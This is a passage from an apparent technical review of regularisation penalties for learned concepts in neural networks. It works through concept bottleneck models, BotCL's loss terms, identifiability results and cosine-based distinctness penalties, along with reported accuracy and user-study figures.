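# Regularisation penalties for learned concepts in neural networks, and their effect on accuracy

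## What is a learned concept, and why does accuracy not settle it?

A learned concept is an internal variable of a neural network that represents, or should represent, one thing a person could recognise in the input, such as a yellow head in a photograph of a bird or a complaint about price in a product review. For each input, the network computes a concept activation, a number that indicates how strongly the concept is present. Some networks compute the label from a short list of these activations alone, so a person who knows what each activation means can follow the decision.

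Ordinary training adjusts a network only to predict the labels, which it can do using internal variables that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add penalty terms, or regularisers, to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A penalty grows when the learned concepts lack a property the researcher wants, for instance when two of them respond to the same patch of an image.

### Concepts with and without annotations

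*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this two-step design its name and its usual form. A function g maps the input x to k concept activations, and a function f maps those activations to the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, g might return values near 1 for "yellow head" and "black body" and near 0 for "red wing", and f would turn these into a high score for the right species. A user can also overwrite an activation by hand. Since f receives only the activations, setting "yellow head" to 0 should push the prediction towards some all-black species.

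The concepts in that model come from people. Annotators record which attributes each bird has, and training pulls each activation towards its annotation. This fixes the intended meaning of every concept in advance, but requires manual labelling. More recent systems automate part of this work. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes the list of concepts from the class names, and a vision-language model, which scores how well a text matches an image, supplies the target activations.

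The alternative is to let training discover the concepts. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network called BotCL, in which the researcher chooses only the number of concepts. Each concept is a prototype, a learned vector that the network compares with every location in the image. The network condenses the matches into one activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a single linear layer computes the label from these activations. On a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, the five concepts shown fell on different parts of the body, including the wing, back and feet. One covered the yellow head, although no annotation mentioned heads. When Wang and colleagues set that activation to 0 and retrieved the images with the most similar activations, the top eight included more black-headed birds. Switching off the concept for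 feet didn't change the retrieved images, since nearly every bird in the collection has visible feet. These are selected pictures, but they illustrate what success would look like and show that a recognisable concept can be useless for predicting the label.

Discovery can also start after training. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained network unchanged and search one of its layers for directions that serve as concepts. A concept's activation is the inner product of the layer's output with the concept's direction, set to zero when it falls below a threshold.

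Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the choice between annotating concepts and discovering them as one between trust and scale. Annotation is expensive but gives control over what the concepts mean. Discovery needs no concept labels, but the user must then work out what each concept is. Penalties matter most for discovered concepts, because only the loss shapes their meaning.

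### The penalised objective

Nearly all the methods in this field minimise a sum of the same shape:

L = L_task + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₘPₘ

L_task measures errors on the labels. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. Each P is a penalty, and each λ is the penalty strength, which sets how much that penalty counts relative to L_task. When every λ is 0, only L_task remains, and the network is trained for accuracy alone.

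The joint training scheme of Koh and colleagues fits this pattern with a single kind of penalty, the mismatch between activations and annotations. As λ approaches 0 their model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. As λ grows without limit it becomes a network that learns the concepts first and the labels afterwards. Without annotations, the penalties have to describe good concepts in some other way, and three properties recur:

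- A distinctness penalty grows when different concepts respond to the same thing, as when two activations both follow the yellow head.
- A consistency penalty grows when one concept responds to different things in different images, such as the head in one photograph and a reed in the next.
- An input-alignment penalty grows when an activation depends on parts of the input that do not show the concept, as when "yellow head" rises because there is a marsh behind the bird.

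### Two sets of concepts, one set of predictions

A small example shows the problem with training only for accuracy and seeing which concepts emerge. Suppose a network has two concepts, "yellow head" and "black body", with activations c = (c₁, c₂), and a linear classifier that computes the scores Wc for three species. The weights are (2, 2) for the yellow-headed blackbird, (3, 0) for the yellow warbler and (0, 3) for the all-black Brewer's blackbird. The network predicts the species with the highest score.

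Now rotate the activations by 45 degrees. With R as the rotation matrix, the new activations Rc are

a = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and b = (c₁ + c₂)/√2.

Replacing the classifier W with WR⁻¹ compensates for the change from c to Rc. The classifier's weights become (0, 2.83), (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). Every score stays the same because (WR⁻¹)(Rc) = Wc.

| Bird in the photograph | Original activations (yellow head, black body) | Rotated activations (a, b) | Scores in both networks (yellow-headed blackbird, yellow warbler, Brewer's blackbird) |
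|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-headed blackbird | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 4, 3, 3 |
| Yellow warbler | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2, 3, 0 |
| Brewer's blackbird | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2, 0, 3 |

The two networks make the same prediction for every possible image, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. But only the original concepts have names. The rotated activation a measures the yellowness of the head minus the blackness of the body, so it is 0 both for the yellow-headed blackbird, which has both features, and for a bird with neither.

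Any invertible matrix could replace R, but a rotation is instructive because it leaves one of the most natural penalties unchanged. Suppose the concepts are directions in a layer h of the network, stacked as the rows of a matrix U, so that c = Uh. An orthogonality penalty pushes these directions to be perpendicular and of length one by penalising the distance between UUᵀ and the identity matrix I. The rotated concepts have the directions RU. If UUᵀ = I, then (RU)(RU)ᵀ = RUUᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ = I, so the penalty is still zero after the rotation. The penalty excludes the stretches and shears that would tilt one concept into another, but it is the same for every rotated set of perpendicular axes.

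Two papers use a rotation to align a network's axes with recognisable concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) transform a layer so that its axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any further rotation preserves both properties, so they choose the one that makes example images of each concept score highest on that concept's axis. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in a common space. It reports that the orthogonal components produced by a matrix decomposition do not line up with recognisable concepts, and the method needs an additional rotation towards axes on which most images score near zero.

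In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied the rotation to a real network, an AlexNet image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. They took a layer of 256 units and counted how many different human-labelled visual concepts its individual units detected. After a random rotation of the layer, the count fell by 80%, but the discriminative power stayed exactly the same because the rest of the network can undo the rotation, as WR⁻¹ does above. If training were indifferent to the choice of axes, the rotation should not have lowered the count. So something in ordinary training favours readable axes to some degree, but accuracy does not measure this.

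Forcing activations to be 0 or 1, as one term in BotCL's loss encourages, rules out the rotation in the table, which has values of −0.71 and 1.41. It still allows other substitutions that leave accuracy unchanged. If we keep "yellow head" but replace "black body" with "exactly one of yellow head and black body", the three birds have the activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a linear classifier still gets all three right.

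Tapli and colleagues found a more drastic case in recent concept bottleneck models. When the steps from image features to concepts and from concepts to label are both linear, their matrices multiply into one, so the model is a plain linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. Such models stayed above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when the concept list was random strings of letters. Terms from Roman law also worked. When the researchers added a non-linear layer to the concept step, using an irrelevant list lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. A drop that large makes accuracy a rough check on whether a concept list suits the images, but hardly a check on what each activation means.

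### Identifiability

Concepts are identifiable when the data and the loss determine them, so that repeated training finds the same ones. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, call a discovery method successful if its activations equal PSz, where z holds the true factors behind the image, S rescales each factor and P changes their order. It is therefore harmless if "yellow head" is concept 7 in one run and concept 12 in the next, but a method that mixes head and body in one concept fails.

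In theory, label prediction alone comes closer to this than one might expect. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary classification recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation. They assume that each class forms a cluster around its own centre in the space of factors, that the centres are numerous and spread out, that different factors always give different images, and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. But a linear transformation can still mix the factors, as R mixed head and body in the bird example. The theorem guarantees that a yellow-head direction exists in the layer but does not identify it.

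If two networks make identical predictions and their representations fill the available space, then an invertible linear map connects those representations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved this for a broad family of models. The guarantee can fail when the loss is only close to its minimum. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of networks whose loss is as close to the minimum as one likes, but whose representations no linear map can turn into one another. They rearrange the clusters of examples inside the network and make the classifier's weight vectors very long, so that both networks are almost certain of the same labels. They also observed such mismatches between real classifiers that perform similarly well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

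The problem is worse without any labels. The best-known result on this is a theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled when each of its variables follows a single factor of the data. They proved that if two or more independent factors z generate the images, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each component of f(z) changes with every component of z.

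The bird example shows this for Gaussian factors, because if u and v are independent standard normal variables, then so are (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2. For factors with other distributions, one can reshape each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and reshape back. In every case, z and f(z) can generate the same images with the same probabilities. A method that observes only images therefore cannot tell which factors are the real ones, and a representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for f(z). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

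The theorem concerns arbitrary generating processes with independent factors, so it does not rule out success on real images, which may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. It does show that success requires more than unlabelled images. The method must have a built-in preference, such as a penalty, and the data must suit that preference. Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the penalties of the time worked, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The methods mostly enforced the statistical property that their penalties rewarded, but the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Penalty strength and random seed mattered more, and the researchers found no way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors.

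Several known methods make the factors identifiable, each under its own assumptions. Leemann and colleagues work through the classical ones. Principal component analysis finds the true factors if they are uncorrelated, lie along perpendicular directions and have unequal variances. Without unequal variances, it could not single out one rotation. Concept whitening makes all variances equal, so it needs labelled examples to choose a rotation. Independent component analysis does not require perpendicular directions, but the factors must be statistically independent and at most one of them may be Gaussian. Real birds violate both sets of conditions because their wing colour and head colour are correlated.

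Leemann and colleagues show that factors are identifiable, whatever their correlations, if two conditions hold. The first is that small changes in different factors alter separate groups of pixels, such as those of the wing, the legs and the head. The second is that the network responds only to changes in the factors. This result gives a mathematical reason to care about input alignment, at least for concepts that are parts of objects. Lighting and pose do not meet the first condition because they affect the whole image.

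Sparsity is another candidate. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how the concepts vary across the data, a penalty favouring few dependencies between concepts and observations recovers every concept up to order and a separate, possibly non-linear, rescaling of each. But in practice, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, sparse autoencoders can return very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. These are networks that rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few active concepts out of many. Squires and Ravikumar propose treating every extraction method as a claim about how concepts generate the network's features. This makes the method's assumptions explicit, so one can check whether they determine the concepts.

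The remaining option is supervision, which can be a full set of concept annotations or something weaker, such as a few labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues recommend supervision where researchers cannot justify an assumption.

### The datasets and the two accuracies

A few datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where a concept might be the vertical stroke of a 9. CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Koh and colleagues use 112 yes-or-no attributes of it, such as wing colour and beak shape. Animals with Attributes has photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attributes, such as stripes or hooves, for each. Yeh and colleagues created the synthetic shapes set by generating images from concepts they had fixed beforehand. Wang and colleagues regenerated it with 18,000 images for training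 and 2,000 for evaluation.

On annotated data, researchers report both task accuracy, the share of final labels that the model predicts correctly, and concept accuracy, the share of annotated concepts that it predicts correctly. Either can change without a similar change in the other. On CUB, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck reached a task accuracy of 80.1% and a concept accuracy of 96.9%. When they trained the concept step and the label step independently, task accuracy was only 76.0%, while concept accuracy was almost the same, at 96.6%.

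Concept accuracy is more relevant to interpretability, but it can also mislead. The individual CUB annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. The annotation then depends only on the species, so a network that recognised the species from the beak and inferred its usual attributes would score perfectly on wing colour without using the wing. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue more generally that concept accuracy misses leakage, in which an activation carries information about the label beyond the concept it is named for. They add that even fully disentangled concepts need not match the vocabulary of the person reading them, since a doctor and a patient, for example, need different vocabularies.

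Concept accuracy usually can't be measured for discovered concepts, because there are no annotations to compare them with. Wang and colleagues note that the field has no established alternative, since different sets of concepts can represent the same images equally well. The synthetic shapes set is used mainly to address this problem, because the researcher knows which concepts generated each image and can check whether training found them.

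## What does a full set of concept penalties look like?

The Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL) of Wang and colleagues combines most of the common penalties in one loss and has a mechanism that locates each concept in the image. Its formulas are simple enough to work through by hand.

### From image to label

BotCL starts from an ordinary image network, which for photographs is a pre-trained ResNet. This backbone divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and returns one feature vector for each cell. Let F be the matrix whose columns are these 49 vectors.

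To compare its prototypes with F, BotCL uses a form of slot attention, in which the prototypes are the slots. Let p_j be the prototype of concept j. BotCL adds a code for each cell's position to F, which gives F′, and passes the prototype and the features through two small networks, Q and K. It then computes

a_j = φ(Q(p_j)ᵀK(F′)),

where φ turns the match scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The result is an attention map with one number per cell. If concept 3 has come to mean "yellow head", a₃ should be near 1 in the cells that contain the head and near 0 elsewhere.

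In standard slot attention, a softmax at each location forces the slots' attention to sum to 1, so one slot can gain a region only if others lose it. This competition separates the slots without any penalty. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) measured the effect on photographs of skin lesions. Twelve competing slots covered the whole image with little overlap, and the regions from different random seeds had an agreement score of 0.48. An attention layer without competing slots covered about a quarter of the image and had an agreement score of 0.01.

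BotCL uses this competition only for some datasets. According to the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), φ includes the softmax for datasets such as MNIST, where two concepts rarely occupy the same place. For CUB and ImageNet, φ is a plain sigmoid, which treats each concept separately, because the colour and texture of one patch may be different concepts. The loss therefore has to keep the concepts apart in these photographic datasets.

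The concept activation condenses the attention map into one number:

t_j = tanh(sum of a_j over all cells).

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. One fully attended cell gives an activation of 0.76 and two give 0.96, so the activation depends partly on the area the concept covers. It doesn't measure how concentrated the attention is. Attention of 0.02 in each of the 49 cells gives 0.75, almost the same as one fully attended cell.

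The linear classifier computes the class scores as Wt. A positive weight means that the concept tends to occur with the class, and a negative weight means that it rarely does. During training, BotCL also computes a concept feature, v_j = Fa_j, which is the sum of the cells' feature vectors weighted by their attention. It describes what the concept covered in that image.

### The loss, term by term

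With the default penalty strengths, BotCL minimises

L = L_cls + 0.1 L_self + 0.01 L_con + 0.05 L_dis + 0.1 L_qua.

L_cls is the cross-entropy on the class labels. L_self has two versions, and the researcher picks one to suit the data.

The reconstruction version trains a decoder D to redraw the image x from the activations t alone, and averages the squared error ‖D(t) − x‖² over the images. This is feasible for handwritten digits because a few activations can describe most of the picture. A 7, for example, nearly always has a sharp angle at the top right. In an image of a bird, even fifty activations can't describe where the bird is sitting or what the background looks like.

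For photographs Wang and colleagues therefore use a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another. It first rescales the activations to t̂ = 2t − 1, so that an absent concept counts as −1 and a present one as +1. It then takes pairs of images from the mini-batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step, and adds

- −log σ(t̂·t̂′) if the two images belong to the same class,
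- −log(1 − σ(t̂·t̂′)) if they belong to different classes,

where σ is the sigmoid. Extra weights make up for the scarcity of same-class pairs. Suppose there are four concepts and two images have identical activations, all 0 or 1. Then t̂·t̂′ = 4, and the pair costs 0.02 if both images show the same species but 4.02 if they show different ones. Although Wang and colleagues describe this as self-supervision, it depends on the class labels. It also makes no allowance for similarity between classes: two nearly identical blackbirds count as no more alike than a blackbird and a pelican. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, call the same-class comparison "very crude" and compare altered copies of the same image instead.

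The next two terms are the concept penalties proper. Both use the cosine similarity, sim, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each concept, let H_j be the set of images in the mini-batch whose activation t_j is above the batch average. The consistency penalty is

L_con = −(average of sim(v_j, v_j′) over pairs of images in H_j, averaged over the concepts).

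The loss rises when a concept's features point in different directions in different images. The distinctness penalty is

L_dis = average of sim(v̄_i, v̄_j) over pairs of different concepts,

where v̄_j is the sum of a concept's features over H_j. If concepts 3 and 7 both cover the head, v̄₃ and v̄₇ are almost parallel and the loss is high.

The quantisation loss, L_qua, is the average of (|t̂_j| − 1)² over all concepts and images. It is 0 when every activation is exactly 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when every activation is 0.5. When the loss is small, a reader can treat each concept as either present or absent.

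The default strengths make the two concept penalties very weak. Since a cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, L_con can change the total loss by at most 0.02. Changing all the concepts from identical to perpendicular lowers the loss by 0.05. By comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 200 bird species has a cross-entropy of 5.3. At these strengths, the penalties mainly affect which concepts the network learns among sets that classify about equally well.

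### Where the accuracy comes from

Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with plain networks with the same kind of backbone and a linear classifier. BotCL had 50 concepts for the photographs, 20 for the digits and 15 for the synthetic shapes.

| Network | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
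| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.983 | 0.785 |

With the contrastive loss, BotCL is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the plain network on both sets of photographs and 0.8 points less accurate on MNIST. Two earlier concept-based designs, self-explaining neural networks and ProtoPNet, scored lower on CUB, with accuracies of 0.642 and 0.725. The gains are small, and Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs.

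With 50 concepts, BotCL becomes less accurate than the plain network on more than 200 ImageNet classes. More concepts may help, since in tests with 50 classes, accuracy was highest with 150 concepts on CUB and 100 on ImageNet. But training failed with 300 or more.

Wang and colleagues varied the strength of one penalty at a time and kept the others at their defaults. The consistency and distinctness penalties hardly affected accuracy on CUB and ImageNet, apart from a slight drop on CUB when they were absent, but large values made training fail. Raising the quantisation strength steadily lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to lost information. An activation between 0 and 1 can carry details that the classifier can use, such as the area a concept covers. Very strong quantisation may also make the gradients vanish, so that the network stops learning.

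The contrastive loss, however, improved accuracy at almost every setting, with large gains on CUB and the synthetic shapes and a smaller one on ImageNet, which has more training images. So BotCL's small lead over the plain network comes mostly from the contrastive loss, and there is little sign that better concepts produce it. Wang and colleagues find the size of the effect interesting because the contrastive loss uses the same labels as the classification loss. A plain ResNet trained with a similar contrastive loss would show whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy, but their comparison doesn't include one.

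Independent results are mixed. Huang and colleagues retrained BotCL on five medical datasets, starting from DINOv3, a much larger pre-trained image encoder. BotCL fell below a linear classifier when the encoder stayed fixed, so they adjusted all of the encoder's weights, as they did for any such method. BotCL then reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 79.5% on skin lesions and 69.2% on 21 types of bone-marrow cell, compared with 71.1% and 59.4% for a linear classifier on the fixed encoder. BotCL had an advantage in this comparison because only its encoder was adjusted. Even so, a classifier that applied attention to the fixed encoder did slightly better than BotCL on bone marrow, at 70.1%, and clearly better on chest X-rays.

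### Whether the concepts have the intended properties

Low loss terms do not guarantee good concepts, so Wang and colleagues also checked the concepts directly on the synthetic shapes. Each image has several shapes in separate cells of a 7 × 7 grid. Five of the 15 kinds of shape determine the labels through logical rules, and the other ten are noise. For example, one label applies when shape 2, 3 or 5 is present, and another applies when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present.

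The *Supplementary Materials* define the measurements. A concept covers a shape in an image if the region it attends to contains more than 90% of the shape's area. Its coverage of a shape is the share of images containing that shape in which the concept covers it. Each of the five shapes is then paired with one concept so that total coverage is as high as possible. Purity is a concept's coverage of its own shape divided by the sum of its coverage of all five. A concept that always covers its own shape and covers only one other shape, a third of the time, has a purity of 0.75.

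With 15 concepts, BotCL had an average purity of 0.744, while k-means, which only clusters the grid cells' feature vectors, reached 0.978. K-means had the highest purity for every number of concepts tested, so the backbone's features were already good enough to tell the shapes apart. BotCL had higher average coverage of the paired shape (0.925 against 0.816) and much higher accuracy (0.998 against 0.747).

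The formulas may explain why the penalties leave BotCL's concepts impure. Suppose concept A always covers shapes 1 and 2 together, while concept B covers shape 3. A's feature is the same mixture in every image, so it is consistent. If the three shapes have perpendicular features, then A and B are also perpendicular, so they are perfectly distinct. L_dis discourages two concepts from sharing a shape, but neither penalty discourages one concept from covering two shapes.

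Other parts of the loss may favour such mixtures. A linear classifier cannot compute "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3" from one activation per shape, and five of the 15 labels involve a rule of this kind, so high accuracy requires some concepts that respond to combinations of shapes. The quantisation loss may also favour mixtures. Each shape occupies one grid cell, and a concept confined to one cell can't have an activation above 0.76, which leaves a quantisation loss of 0.23. Spreading to a second cell reduces the loss to 0.005. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

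Their measure of distinctness should also be interpreted with care. It averages the absolute difference in coverage between pairs of concepts over the five shapes, and BotCL scored 0.452 against 0.272 for k-means. If every concept covered its own shape perfectly and nothing else, any two concepts would differ on two of the five shapes, for a score of 0.4. BotCL can exceed this only because some of its concepts cover more than one shape, so part of its apparent distinctness comes from the same breadth that lowers its purity. Changing the penalty strengths did change the measurements on this dataset, so the penalties do affect the concepts, although accuracy changed little.

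The results of a user study were more favourable. Wang and colleagues showed people images with a concept's attention map drawn over them and asked them to choose a description from a fixed vocabulary, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, participants also judged random scribbles and concepts that the researchers had marked by hand.

| Dataset and concepts | Discovery rate | Agreement | Overlap between concepts |
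|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| CUB, BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| CUB, random | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |
| MNIST, marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| MNIST, BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| MNIST, random | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |

The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "none of them", and agreement measures how often two participants chose the same description. Overlap measures how similar the answers were for different concepts, so a low value is better. Participants could usually recognise something in BotCL's bird concepts and agreed on it nearly as often as they did for the hand-marked ones. There is weaker evidence that the concepts were distinct, because the overlap of 0.549 on CUB is closer to the value for random scribbles than to that for hand-marked concepts. Many answers named the same few things, especially wings,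 legs and the colour black.

The study has several limitations. On MNIST, participants saw only the eight of 20 concepts that became active. Some of these covered two different parts of a digit, so participants could give two descriptions for one concept, which is a sign of the same impurity as in the synthetic shapes. Participants also saw the images with the highest activations, where a concept should look most consistent. The study did not include BotCL trained without the penalties, so it shows that the whole system yields recognisable concepts but not how much the penalties contributed.

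### A stronger consistency term: E-BotCL

*Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps BotCL's loss and its default strengths and adds another contrastive term. Its network, E-BotCL, makes a second copy of each image's feature map with some values randomly removed, and runs slot attention on both copies. A small extra network predicts the concept vectors of one copy from those of the other. The new loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between prediction and target, so it is low when the damaged copy leads to the same concepts as the intact one. It needs no labels and has a weight of 1 in the total loss, a hundred times that of BotCL's consistency penalty.

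Accuracy barely changed. With 20 concepts, E-BotCL reached 0.726 on CUB and 0.770 on 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.725 and 0.768 for BotCL. In an ablation on CUB, accuracy rose from 0.7733 for BotCL to 0.7772 for the full system, while training time rose from 65 to 107 minutes. The paper's two accuracies for BotCL on CUB, 0.725 and 0.7733, differ by almost five points, over ten times the largest gain from the new parts.

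The reported improvement in the concepts is much larger. In a user study, the discovery rate rose from 0.390 for BotCL to 1.000 for E-BotCL, and agreement rose from 0.247 to 0.695. But BotCL's discovery rate had been 0.874 in the original study. In Cheng and colleagues' version of BotCL, three concepts never became active and several others were active in only two to four images, so participants often had little to recognise. Part of the gap may therefore come from an unusually poor BotCL run. The loss and its default strengths were the same in both papers, so results from a single run can be misleading.

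Distinctness did not clearly improve either. Participants' descriptions overlapped less for E-BotCL, at 0.171 against 0.249, but the average similarity between different concepts was slightly higher, at 0.592 against 0.578. Cheng and colleagues interpret the higher value as a sign that the concepts are meaningfully related, though it would be slightly worse under BotCL's own distinctness penalty. The ablation covers accuracy and the amount of computation but not concept quality, so it doesn't show which of the added parts made the concepts easier to recognise.

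### The same penalties for text: ECO-Concept

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to documents. Its model, ECO-Concept, replaces the grid cells with the words or word fragments of a text, which the language model RoBERTa turns into feature vectors. Twenty concepts compete for each word. A concept's activation is the sum of its attention over the text, and a linear classifier computes the label from the activations.

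ECO-Concept has no quantisation or contrastive loss, so its ablation tests the two concept penalties more directly than BotCL's does. Both penalties use squared distances instead of cosine similarities. The consistency penalty grows with the distance between a concept's features in different texts, and the distinctness penalty falls as the average features of different concepts move apart. Sun and colleagues put a minus sign in both the distinctness loss and its strength, −0.01. The two signs would cancel, and the term would reward similar concepts. One of the signs is presumably a mistake, because removing the term made the concepts less distinct on all seven datasets.

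The table averages their ablation results over these datasets, which include restaurant reviews, news articles and citations in scientific papers.

| Penalties used | Task accuracy | Concepts with a clear meaning | Unique concepts | Coherence of top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.878 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Without consistency | 0.872 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Without distinctness | 0.873 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

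Each penalty adds only about half a percentage point of accuracy, but two or three understandable concepts out of 20. The benefit varies by dataset. On hotel reviews, the number of concepts with a clear meaning was the same with both penalties as with either one removed. On scientific citations, it fell from 11 to five without the consistency penalty and to three without the distinctness penalty. The two penalties also reinforce each other. On three datasets, removing consistency reduced the number of unique concepts more than removing distinctness did, apparently because fewer concepts had any clear meaning to begin with.

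Even with both penalties, well over a third of the concepts had no clear meaning on average. Sun and colleagues therefore add a second training stage with a comprehensibility loss. GPT-4o, a large language model, briefly summarises what the texts that most activate a concept have in common. A smaller model then uses only this summary to mark matching words in other texts. The loss is the squared difference between these marks and the concept's attention, weighted more heavily for concepts that influence the classification more. If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, the target is zero attention, which pushes the concept towards switching off.

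After this stage, between 60% and 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset, and accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. A language model also judged which concepts were meaningful and unique, which makes those percentages somewhat circular. In a more independent test, people saw four highlighted texts and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. They succeeded in 70% to 90% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better than with any of the three other discovery methods compared.

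Sun and colleagues also ran the second stage without the comprehensibility loss, training for just as long on the classification loss and the two concept penalties. On some datasets, the concepts became less meaningful, less distinct and less coherent than before. They suggest this happened because texts with different meanings can have feature vectors that lie close together. A concept that mixes such texts already has a low consistency loss, and further training on that loss may bring the vectors closer together without separating the meanings.

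## How are concepts kept different from one another?

A penalty that keeps concepts apart needs a measure of how similar two concepts are. Most methods, including BotCL, represent each concept as a vector and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A text classifier can also count the words that two concepts share. Some networks don't compare concepts and instead train each one on its own label. These penalties are lowest for different arrangements of the concepts, so they do not all make concepts distinct in the same way.

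### Mean cosine and squared cosine

Suppose three concepts have the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine of two unit vectors is their inner product, so the three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The simplest distinctness penalty is the mean of these cosines, 1.4/3 = 0.467. The main alternative squares the cosines first, giving 0.64, 0 and 0.36, and takes the mean of those, 0.333. If the rows of U are the concept vectors, the squared version is, up to a constant factor, the orthogonality penalty on the distance between UUᵀ and I, because the diagonal entries of UUᵀ are already 1 and the other entries are the cosines.

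The two penalties have different minima. For m unit vectors u₁, …, uₘ,

‖u₁ + … + uₘ‖² = m + m(m − 1) × (mean cosine).

The squared length of the sum of m unit vectors can't be negative, so the mean cosine between pairs can't fall below −1/(m − 1). It reaches that value when the vectors sum to zero. Three unit vectors sum to zero only if they lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. The mean squared cosine is instead lowest when every pair is at a right angle.

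| Three unit vectors | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| All at right angles | 0 | 0 |
| 120 degrees apart | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Concepts can all be perpendicular to one another only if there are at least as many dimensions as concepts. With m concepts in d dimensions and m greater than d, the mean squared cosine between concepts can't go below (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). This minimum is 0.25 for three concepts in a plane, but 0.00095 for 1,000 concepts in 512 dimensions. The second figure corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.03, so a large layer has room for many nearly perpendicular concepts.

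A penalty on the mean cosine can miss duplicate concepts because negative cosines cancel positive ones. Squaring the cosines prevents this. For example, four concepts with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) form two pairs of exact duplicates. Because the vectors sum to zero, their mean cosine is −1/3, the lowest possible value for four vectors, but their mean squared cosine is 1, the maximum. The problem can't arise if all the vectors have non-negative entries, like the outputs of many network layers, because their cosines are never below zero and both penalties are lowest when the vectors are at right angles.

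### A penalty for concepts in a trained network

Yeh and colleagues, who search a trained network for concept directions, use the mean cosine as one half of a two-term regulariser:

Concepts can be kept different from one another by penalising similarity between their vectors. One regulariser that does this, when maximised, is R = λ₁ × (average of Φ(x)·c_k over the K patches closest to each concept) − λ₂ × (average of c_j·c_k over pairs of different concepts), where Φ(x) is the network's representation of patch x and c_k is the vector for concept k. The first term rewards each concept for matching its closest patches, and the second penalises concepts for resembling one another. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term.

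Here c_k is the unit vector of concept k, and Φ(x) is the network's feature vector for image patch x, also scaled to length one. The search maximises R together with completeness, which measures how accurately the labels can be recovered from the concept activations. The first term of R moves each concept towards a group of similar patches, and the second moves the concepts away from one another.

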